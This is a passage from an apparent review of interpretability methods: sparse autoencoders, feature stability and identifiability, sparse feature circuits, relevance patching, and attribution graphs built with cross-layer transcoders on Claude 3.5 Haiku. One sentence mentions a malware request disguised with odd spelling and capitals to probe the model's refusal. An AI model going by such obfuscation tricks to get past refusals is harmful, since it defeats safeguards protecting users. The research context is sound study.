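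Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they counted how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers activated on a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still activated on only one or a few. Some features in trained models activated on a wide range of tokens and also had high interpretability scores, as one would expect of features for abstract ideas. Bricken and colleagues had found that interpretability scores distinguished trained from random models, though their models had only one layer. SAEs can therefore pick up learned structure, but an average interpretability score is poor evidence that they have.

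### Clustering activations without a dictionary

Plain clustering can also produce groups of text that are easy to label. One test used k-means, which groups nearby points around their average, to sort activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into 64 clusters, then split these repeatedly until there were 2,048. Many had an obvious theme, such as place names, biomedical terms or "in" at the start of a sentence.

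In the coherence test, a language model was given 20 passages from one cluster and 20 from 20 different clusters, and had to pick the set that belonged together. It chose correctly about 97% of the time, compared with 79% in the same test on SAE features.

However, the setup favoured clustering. Each of the 64 clusters had around 161,000 examples, so the judge saw only the most typical 0.01%. The SAE's 65,536 features had about 39 examples each, so the 20 passages shown for a feature included weak and untypical ones. Clustering also shares a limitation with QDG, because it assigns each activation to exactly one cluster. The test didn't include random models or repeated runs, the two checks on which SAEs have done worst.

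### Agreement between training runs

If a model has one true set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs that start from different random weights should learn the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order and matched each feature in one with its best counterpart in the other. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

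Separately trained SAEs shared 42% of their features for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear labels, so any single run misses features that a person would find meaningful. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

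Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most substantial reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and compared only decoder directions.

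When Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2, removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. This was true even though they removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features also responded more often to punctuation or fragments of words. When they trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, so the method also distinguished the trained model from a random one.

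They argue that even the unstable features are not noise, because individual directions changed from run to run but together filled much the same part of the space. In an artificial example, the team placed 80 directions freely in 32 dimensions and confined another 20 to a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. All the SAEs found the plane, but each divided it up differently. This shows that shared planes can cause instability, though not that they cause all of it in GPT-2.

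Stable features can still be wrong. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were much more stable than TopK ones in both studies, and in GPT-2 only 0.3% of their features were unstable. But they reconstructed the activations less well, and an SAE could learn "blue square" in every run simply because that feature always gives the lowest training loss. Features with matching labels may also play different roles in the model. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* that the effect of ablating a feature for a single word depended on which family of SAEs it came from, even on the same language model.

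### The identifiability problem

These disagreements have a mathematical cause. Suppose the activations really are sums of features, $x = Dz$, with the directions in $D$ and the strengths in $z$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$x = Dz = (DA)(A^{-1}z)$$

so the directions $DA$ with the strengths $A^{-1}z$ fit every activation just as well. There are infinitely many choices of $A$, and more data would not help to choose between them. A model is identifiable if the data allow only one answer, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering the features. Without further assumptions, this one isn't.

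SAEs add the assumption of sparsity, which means that only a few features are active at once. Most choices of $A$ turn a short list of active features into a long one, so requiring short lists rules them out. Whether only one choice remains depends on the features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the features are identifiable if, among other conditions, the number that occur at once is limited and their directions are almost perpendicular. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs can fully recover features so rare that two almost never occur together. In practice, SAEs use dozens or hundreds of features per token, so this guarantee doesn't cover them.

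Even a perfectly stable dictionary would not settle the matter. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that two encoders can share the same dictionary and reconstruct equally well, yet activate different features on the same input. The three directions in the earlier example already allow this, since (1.2, 1.6) has two exact descriptions. Nelson and colleagues give a condition that excludes such cases. For any features that are active on either of two inputs, it requires

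$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every choice of strengths $z$, positive or negative, with a small $\delta$. In other words, no combination of these features may nearly cancel out. In the example, subtracting one description from the other gives strengths of 1.2, 1.6 and −2.0. Their squares sum to 8, but the directions add up to exactly zero, so the condition fails for any $\delta$ below 1.

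Features must also occur in enough different combinations. If blue things were always square, an autoencoder could not separate the two features, however much text it was trained on. Nelson and colleagues modified the TopK design with these conditions in mind and got lower reconstruction error and better agreement between runs. They define identifiability as this agreement and treat it as a minimum requirement for finding a model's real concepts.

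Another response is to make the directions overlap less. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, added an overlap penalty to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems did not fall. But they also retrained the language model around the SAE, so the features describe the altered model.

Feature learning can also use information about the model's behaviour. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues sort a model's responses into classes, such as refusing and complying. They assume that, for each underlying concept, some input can be moved from one class to another by changing only that concept. Under this and one further assumption, they prove that their method recovers the concepts up to order and scale. The method needs no concept labels, but someone has to choose the behaviour first, a step that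 learning from raw text was supposed to avoid.

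## Sparse feature circuits built from raw text

An SAE gives researchers a list of features but doesn't show which of them cause a particular prediction. QDG groups predictions that may share a mechanism, but researchers still have to find the mechanism. Marks and colleagues combined the two methods. They clustered predictions from ordinary text, then searched for a circuit made of SAE features for each cluster, which they call a sparse feature circuit. Their main test model was Pythia-70M, a six-layer model that is the smallest in the Pythia suite.

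### Features and errors as nodes

The researchers trained one SAE on the embeddings (the initial token vectors) and three for each layer, one each on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each of the 19 SAEs has 32,768 features, so there are about 620,000 candidate features at every token position, nearly all of them inactive at any one time.

An SAE splits an activation $x$ into features and a remainder:

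$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The equation is exact because the error is defined as the remainder. Replacing $x$ with the right-hand side therefore leaves the model's output unchanged, but it lets a researcher alter each feature's strength separately. The feature strengths and the errors become the nodes of the graph.

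The errors are too large to leave out, since they make up between 1% and 17% of the variance, depending on the SAE. When Marks and colleagues replaced the residual stream after the fourth layer with its reconstruction, the model's loss rose by 0.58 nats, equivalent to cutting the probability of every correct token by 44%. Keeping the errors as nodes shows how much of a behaviour the features fail to explain. But nobody can label an error node, and each one is a vector of 512 numbers, whereas a feature node is a single number.

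The errors also complicate the gradients. Suppose an activation is 5, its reconstruction is 4 and the error is 1. If the software recalculates the error whenever a feature changes, raising the reconstruction to 4.5 lowers the error to 0.5 and the total stays at 5, so every feature would appear to have no effect. The team therefore held the error fixed while computing the gradients for features, so that the total in this example would rise to 5.5.

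### Scoring nodes and edges

For a feature, the first-order attribution score uses the slope of the metric along the feature's direction:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i = (\nabla_x m \cdot v_i)\,(f_{i,\text{patch}} - f_{i,\text{clean}})$$

Suppose a feature for plural nouns has strength 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers", and the metric (the log probability of "are" minus that of "is") rises by 0.4 for each unit of strength. The score is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so switching the feature on should multiply the odds of "are" over "is" by about 3.3. Marks and colleagues instead used integrated gradients with ten points in their experiments. They kept every node whose average score exceeded a threshold in absolute value, so a circuit can include features that make the wrong answer more likely.

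An edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$ should measure only what $u$ does to the metric through its direct effect on $d$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{u \to d} = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d\,\big|_{\text{others fixed}} \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

If the plural-noun feature directly raises a later verb feature by 0.5 per unit, and the metric rises by 0.4 per unit of the verb feature, the edge scores 0.4 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.6. The noun feature might also raise the verb feature through a third feature between them. That effect is counted in the edges into and out of the third feature, so including it here would count it twice. Edges have their own threshold, often a tenth of the node threshold.

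Marks and colleagues then combined the scores over many examples. In sentences built from a template, the third word always has the same role, so they treated a feature at position three as a different node from the same feature at position five, and averaged each node's scores over the examples. Positions in ordinary text don't line up this way, so they summed each feature's scores over all positions in an example and then averaged the sums over the examples, which means each feature appears in the circuit at most once.

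### The test on subject–verb agreement

Before turning to raw text, the team tested the method on a task with contrasting pairs. The model had to choose the verb form that matched the subject in four kinds of sentence:

| Structure | Example | Verb forms compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
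| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

The two sentences in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. The researchers found circuits on one set of pairs and measured faithfulness on another, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value at that position.

Marks and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance. When they applied the same method to neurons, they needed about 1,500 to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Feature circuits also did well on completeness. Ablating a few of their nodes eliminated the model's ability to do the task, whereas this took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

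These node counts leave out the part of the mechanism in the first two of Pythia's six layers. Those layers mostly process particular words, and the test sentences used different words from the ones used to find the circuits. Marks and colleagues therefore let those two layers run normally and measured faithfulness only from the third layer onward.

The counts also treat each error node as one feature. The team tested how much this mattered by removing error nodes. Removing those in the residual stream made performance drop sharply, and no circuit of any size could fully restore it. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes reduced performance less. The features therefore explain part of the behaviour compactly, and some of the rest passes through vectors that the SAEs failed to describe.

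People also found the features easier to understand than neurons. Raters scored interpretability out of 100, giving an average of 62 to features from the circuits, 53 to randomly chosen features, and 30 to neurons from the agreement circuits. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so the absolute scores might differ for other people.

Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit for agreement across a relative clause was small enough to label by hand. In "The girls that the teacher sees", some features detect that "girls" is plural and promote plural verbs in general. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and help carry the number of "girls" past "teacher" to the position where the model predicts the verb. The circuit for prepositional phrases shared more than 85% of its features with this one, so the model seems to handle both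 kinds of interruption similarly.

This labelled circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the detailed explanation covers about a fifth of what the model does on these sentences. Gemma's labelled circuit had 223 nodes and the same faithfulness. The result of "under 100 nodes for most of the performance" is an average over four structures, which can hide large differences between them.

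### From raw text to thousands of circuits

For the unsupervised version, nobody wrote sentences or chose a behaviour. Marks and colleagues started with The Pile and Pythia-70M, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They selected tokens that the model predicted correctly with a loss below 0.1 or 0.3 nats, depending on the experiment. They dropped any token that the model could have predicted by copying a two-token sequence from earlier in the text.
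2. They represented each prediction as a vector and clustered the vectors.
3. For each cluster, they took the token that actually came next in the text as the target. The metric was the model's loss on that token.
4. They estimated how much this loss would change if each feature or error were set to zero, combined the scores over positions and examples, and applied the thresholds.

The second step extends QDG. Besides weight gradients, the team clustered predictions by the model's activations, by the strengths of SAE features, and by the attribution scores of either. A cluster based on attribution scores contains predictions that appear to depend on the same parts of the model, which is closer to what a circuit is meant to capture. For most of these variants, the team clustered 8,192 predictions. With weight gradients, they clustered 100,000 by compressing each gradient to 30,000 numbers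 with a random projection and using a faster clustering algorithm.

The method produced thousands of circuits, which the team put online without labels. People still chose the text, the loss limit, the number of clusters and the thresholds, but none of these choices specified a behaviour to look for.

A circuit built from pairs contains whatever makes the difference between "is" and "are", but one built from raw text can also contain everything that makes a verb likely at that point, including features for the language or the type of document. For example, suppose a feature has strength 3 on both "The teacher" and "The teachers". The paired test gives it a score of zero because its strength doesn't change. Zero ablation changes its strength from 3 to 0, so it gets a nonzero score if it affects the prediction at all.

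### Clusters that mixed mechanisms

Marks and colleagues labelled the circuits of two clusters in detail. In cluster 382, the model continues a sequence, for example by predicting "4" in instructions that already contain "Step 1", "Step 2" and "Step 3". Features in the early layers respond to particular number tokens such as "3", while those in somewhat later layers respond to the same number in several forms, including "iii" and "Three".

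From there the circuit uses two kinds of mechanism. Some attention features in layer 3 perform general succession, promoting the next item for many numbers and letters. Other features are much narrower, such as one that responds when a word that came before "3" appears again, as in "Chapter 3 … Chapter", and brings forward information from the "3". This is a form of induction, where a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and uses what followed it. Copying alone would predict "3" again, but a layer 5 feature that specifically turns "3" into "4" in such lists combines the copied number with the succession step.

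In cluster 475, the next word is always "to", usually before a verb. The circuit first detects words that often take an infinitive, such as "remember" or "require". One group of features then promotes "to" directly after a suitable word, as in "They were excited to". Another responds to an object between that word and "to", as in "They asked us to". Both groups affect the output in layer 5, through partly separate features.

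The label "infinitive" may be too specific for the first group, because the examples that Marks and colleagues show include "According to" and "This infection leads to", where "to" is a preposition.

Each cluster looked like a single behaviour until its circuit showed that it combined several mechanisms. This is a useful result, but it also means that the clustering did not group predictions by mechanism, as it was meant to. The averaged scores also can't show how the mechanisms are divided among the examples. If 60% of the examples use only the first route and 40% use only the second, with an effect of 1.0 each time, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. They would be the same if every example used both routes at those strengths. A third route with an effect of 2.0 in a tenth of the examples would average 0.2 and be left out of the circuit, because the threshold for cluster 475 was 0.25.

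The paper reports no faithfulness scores for the circuits built from raw text, and Marks and colleagues call evaluating both clusters and circuits an important open problem. Their main evidence is that the pipeline rediscovered succession and induction, which other researchers had already studied in attention heads using examples written for the purpose. That is a good sign, since the pipeline was not set up to look for either. But these are only two labelled circuits out of thousands, selected as illustrations, so they are weak evidence about the typical circuit. A basic test would be to ablate everything outside each circuit on new members of its cluster, and to compare the result with circuits for random groups of predictions.

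### A replication on five prompts

One group of researchers replicated the circuit-finding step in GPT-2 small and asked whether it could explain individual predictions. They dropped the clustering and traced five prompts separately. For each one, they looked at the feature with the highest score and at the tokens it promoted:

| Prompt | Most likely next token | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
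| Copyright (C | ")" (82%) | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan" (81%) | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again" (95%) | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question" (6%) | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello" (9%) | Code |

The group judged that the top feature matched the prediction in two cases, the closing parenthesis and "question". They followed the strongest edges back from each of these features and found two upstream features whose meaning they couldn't work out and one that responded to casual exclamations. Two of the three upstream features were the same for both prompts, even though one prompt was a copyright notice and the other a line from *Hamlet*. The group concluded that the graphs did not explain why the model made its predictions.

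Five hand-picked prompts can't establish how often the method works. Even in a random sample, two successes in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The count also depends on who is judging, because surnames of people named Michael come close to "Jordan", and "Again" is itself a capitalised transition word. The upstream edges are a more serious problem. The method is supposed to explain how features combine, but these edges were uninformative even where the final feature made sense. These results are enough to show that the method can't be relied on to explain an arbitrary prediction.

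The group blamed the SAEs for what went wrong, because each SAE describes the model at only one point. They thought that researchers would need cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. But their experiment didn't rule out other causes. They scored features with a plain gradient, whereas Marks and colleagues had used integrated gradients. They also looked at single prompts, whereas the original pipeline averages over a cluster and so plays down features that matter in only one example. The recurring upstream features might also be of a kind that Marks and colleagues found in Gemma and left out when labelling their circuits. Those features are active mainly on the marker at the start of a text, have large indirect effects and are hard to interpret.

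### Relevance patching

Plain gradients can be very poor estimates. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative, relevance patching, which takes about as much compute as the first-order score. It keeps the change in activation but replaces the gradient with a coefficient computed using special rules for the nonlinear parts of the network.

A single-neuron example shows why this can help. The MLPs in GPT-2 use the GELU function, which multiplies its input $x$ by a number $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. At $x = -0.75$, $\Phi(x)$ is about 0.227, so the output is −0.170. Setting the input to zero would therefore change the output by 0.170. But the function is almost flat at $x = -0.75$, with a gradient of about 0.001, so the first-order estimate of this change is nearly zero. Relevance patching treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant and uses 0.227 as the slope, which gives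 the correct estimate of 0.227 × 0.75 = 0.170.

The rule is exact here only because the new input is zero. If the new input were 1, the true change would be 1.01 and the rule's estimate would be 0.40, which is still closer than the gradient's estimate of 0.002.

Similar rules hold constant the attention weights and the number by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer. Where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the method halves their contributions. Without the halving, multiplying each quantity by its gradient and adding the results would give twice the product. For quantities 2 and 3, the sum would be 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, while their product is 6.

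Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with true activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences for indirect object identification, in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for first-order scores and 0.956 for relevance patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. They repeated the subject-verb agreement test in Pythia-70M with the SAEs of Marks and colleagues. There, relevance patching found feature circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using a fraction of the computation.

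The advantage of relevance patching depends on the size of the circuit's parts. On a benchmark for finding circuits among whole attention heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1, it had the same average score as a first-order method. It also needs rules suited to each model's architecture. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues always supplied a contrasting input in their tests, so their results don't directly show how well the method works on raw text.

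### Whether the comparison with neurons was fair

The comparison of 1,500 neurons with 100 features, which seemed to strongly favor SAEs, depended on an unusual definition of a neuron. The word normally means one of the intermediate numbers inside an MLP, just after the nonlinear function. Marks and colleagues used it for any single coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs.

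*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this matters. The nonlinear function acts on each intermediate number, or neuron, separately, which makes it useful for individual neurons to have particular roles. The MLP then mixes all the neurons into its output, whose coordinates have no such special role. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single active neuron can write to all 4,096 output coordinates, so a circuit might need thousands of coordinates to represent the contribution of one neuron.

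They repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs to find each circuit and 40 to evaluate it. Circuits made of true MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. With integrated gradients, SAE features still had a modest advantage. Relevance patching closed that gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Results from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were similar, although Marks and colleagues had needed 50,000 neurons in Gemma-2-2B.

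The better scores alone could not have produced this result. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had used relevance patching with the older definition of a neuron, and still needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia's performance. However, the total of 200 is not directly comparable to the original 100 features, because Arora and colleagues used a different model and built each circuit from one kind of unit, whereas the earlier circuits combined attention, MLPs and the residual stream.

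In the experiment most relevant to raw text, Arora and colleagues withheld the contrasting sentences and scored each neuron against zero, as in the unsupervised pipeline. True neurons again gave much smaller circuits than output coordinates. This approach requires no SAE training and has no error nodes. But the evaluation still compared the right verb form with the wrong one, and the sentences still came from the agreement templates, so the experiment in effect tested the circuit-finding step on perfectly clean clusters.

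Small circuits of neurons can still be hard to understand. The low interpretability ratings in the earlier study are inconclusive because they covered the same mixture of coordinates. In a more encouraging example, Arora and colleagues' method selected 257 neurons for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using automatically written descriptions, they picked 23 neurons with clear meanings and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. In most of 50 similar questions, they could make the model name the state instead of its capital by scaling a single neuron.

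These 23 neurons are a hand-picked tenth of the circuit, and the researchers say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. It has even more edges. Starting with 1,000 neurons for the agreement task, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. SAE features may still be easier to interpret, but the agreement test no longer shows that they make smaller circuits.

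### Adding up scores over positions

The circuits from raw text have another weakness, which comes from adding up each feature's scores over all positions. Suppose the threshold is 0.4, as it was for cluster 382, and two features have these scores:

| Feature | First position | Second position | Sum | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −0.70 | 0.20 | No |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Yes |

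Feature A has by far the larger effects, but they cancel. Feature B qualifies by having small effects in two places.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems for edges between attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, on indirect object identification. They ranked the edges twice, once letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions and once adding their absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking method was used on different subsets of the data. A similar comparison for edges with many small effects gave differences of 17.5% and 3.6%, respectively.

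They solve this by scoring every edge separately at each position. This requires edges that cross positions, because attention moves information from one token to another. For each attention head, they estimate the effect of replacing the query, key or value with a counterfactual one. The query represents the information sought at the current position, the key determines how strongly an earlier position matches the query, and the value is the information the head copies. They tested the method on completing the year in which a war ended, a task that had also been used to test ACDC. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as the ones that ignored position, but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

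Every prompt in that task has the same number of tokens. For text of varying length, Haklay and colleagues divide each example into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can define the spans and mark them in each example, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human-defined spans. The method still sums scores within each span, so opposing effects can cancel in a long one.

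The researchers tested this on attention heads and MLPs, not on SAE features, and on tasks whose examples share an overall structure, which clusters from raw text may lack. For example, cluster 382 includes both numbered instructions and a list of numbers in computer code. "The previous number" might be a sensible span for both, but a person or model would first have to identify what the examples have in common.

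## Attribution graphs for single prompts

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, introduced a method based on cross-layer transcoders, which the group behind the GPT-2 small replication thought necessary. Given one prompt and one output token, the method produces an attribution graph, which shows how much each active part contributed to later parts and to the output. The paper used an 18-layer research model, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from October 2024.

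### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An MLP is nonlinear, so the effect of one input feature depends on which others are active. This makes it hard to work out how the MLP turns input features into output features, and an SAE doesn't describe that step. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly an input activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output.

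A standard transcoder covers one layer. But models often strengthen the same signal layer after layer, and separate transcoders then need a new copy of the feature each time. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that single-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace such a chain with one feature, which takes its input from one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

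$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the prediction of the MLP's output. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty applies a tanh function to each feature's strength. Because tanh levels off, making a strong feature stronger barely increases the penalty, which should reduce the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

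The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For the 18-layer model, a CLT with 10 million features, 88 of them active per token, had an error of about 11.5%. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B model would take about 3,844 hours.

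### Making the connections linear

Swapping every MLP for the CLT's predictions gives a replacement model. Its most likely next token matched that of the 18-layer model on about 50% of test prompts. Barez and colleagues still give this figure in their November 2026 review. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy cases. Even so, the replacement model is too inaccurate to stand in for the original, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt.

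They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream, and fix both at those values in the replacement model. At each layer and position, they add an error term for whatever the CLT failed to predict, much as Marks and colleagues did with SAEs. This local replacement model therefore has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt, however inaccurate the CLT is.

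The only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation threshold. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target feature $t$, and the target's total input $h_t$, are

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction, through the residual stream and through attention heads. If a head gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.6, it multiplies what it carries from that position by 0.6.

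Suppose a "Texas" feature has a threshold of 1. A "Dallas" feature with strength 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2.0, a "state" feature contributes 0.6, and an error term contributes −0.2. The total is 2.4, so the "Texas" feature is active. Halving the "Dallas" feature's strength lowers the total to 1.4, and removing the feature lowers it to 0.4, which turns "Texas" off. Unlike attribution scores, these contributions are exact, but they describe the local replacement model rather than the original model.

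### Pruning and grouping

The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential nodes and edges. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. With these values in a matrix $\bar A$, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

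$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar A)^{-1} - I$$

For example, suppose "Texas" directly supplies 20% of the Austin logit's input and 40% of the input to a "say Austin" feature, which supplies 50% of the logit's input. The total influence of "Texas" on the logit is then 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. Because the values are absolute, positive and negative effects can't cancel, whereas they could in the circuits from raw text.

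By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This usually removes nine in ten nodes. The graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people group features with similar roles into "supernodes". For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. The researchers grouped these into one supernode because only the initial D mattered for this prompt.

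### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers traced the graph back from "Austin", labelled the features based on the text that activated them, and grouped them. In the graph, the "Dallas" group activates the "Texas" group, and the "capital" group activates a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise the Austin logit, partly through a "say Austin" group. The graph also contains a shortcut alongside this two-step route, with direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" features.

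They then changed the features in Haiku itself, using groups they had chosen before seeing any results. To suppress a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their original strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

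For the last test, the researchers traced a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a corresponding "California" group. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", the model answered "Sacramento". Some other swaps, all involving places that aren't US states, needed stronger activation.

The Sacramento result alone doesn't prove that Haiku normally goes through Texas, because strong enough "California" features might produce "Sacramento" regardless of how the model had arrived at "Austin". The selective effects of suppressing "Dallas" and "capital" make the two-step account more convincing. But suppressing a feature with a negative multiple does more than remove it. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative multiples to change the output meaningfully, and suspect this is because their interventions capture only part of each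 mechanism.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The method's biggest gap is that it does not explain attention. It takes the attention weights as given, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one. It omits the induction step, in which attention selected "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)", but does not explain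 how the model identified that option as correct.

Error terms can also hide the mechanism, because they have no inputs to trace. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

The graphs include only active features, but a model's answer can depend on one feature switching off another. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. To find such cases, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", so they used the contrasting pairs that the method otherwise avoids.

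Features may also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Grouping features by hand partly compensates for this but requires more human judgement.

The supervision is therefore the target token that a person chooses for a prompt. The CLT learns from unlabelled text, and tracing needs no dataset, but a person also has to decide which features belong together and name the groups. With hundreds of nodes to choose from, two people could simplify the same graph into different diagrams.

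### Whether the transcoder takes another route

A CLT learns to reproduce the outputs of MLPs, but it may compute them differently from the model. Suppose one MLP adds a "Copenhagen" signal of strength 1, and the next MLP detects that signal and adds another 1. A CLT can match both outputs with a single feature that adds 1 at each layer, so the total is 2 either way. But if a researcher erases the signal between the two layers, the original model ends up with 0 because the second MLP has nothing to detect, while the CLT ends up with 1 because its feature still adds 1 at the second layer.

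Something similar may happen in the Zagreb analogy. With single-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of these interactions.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much the 18-layer model and its local replacement differ by making the same changes in both. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew with each layer, particularly in the size of the effects. The largest CLTs did somewhat worse, so better reconstruction doesn't ensure a more faithful mechanism.

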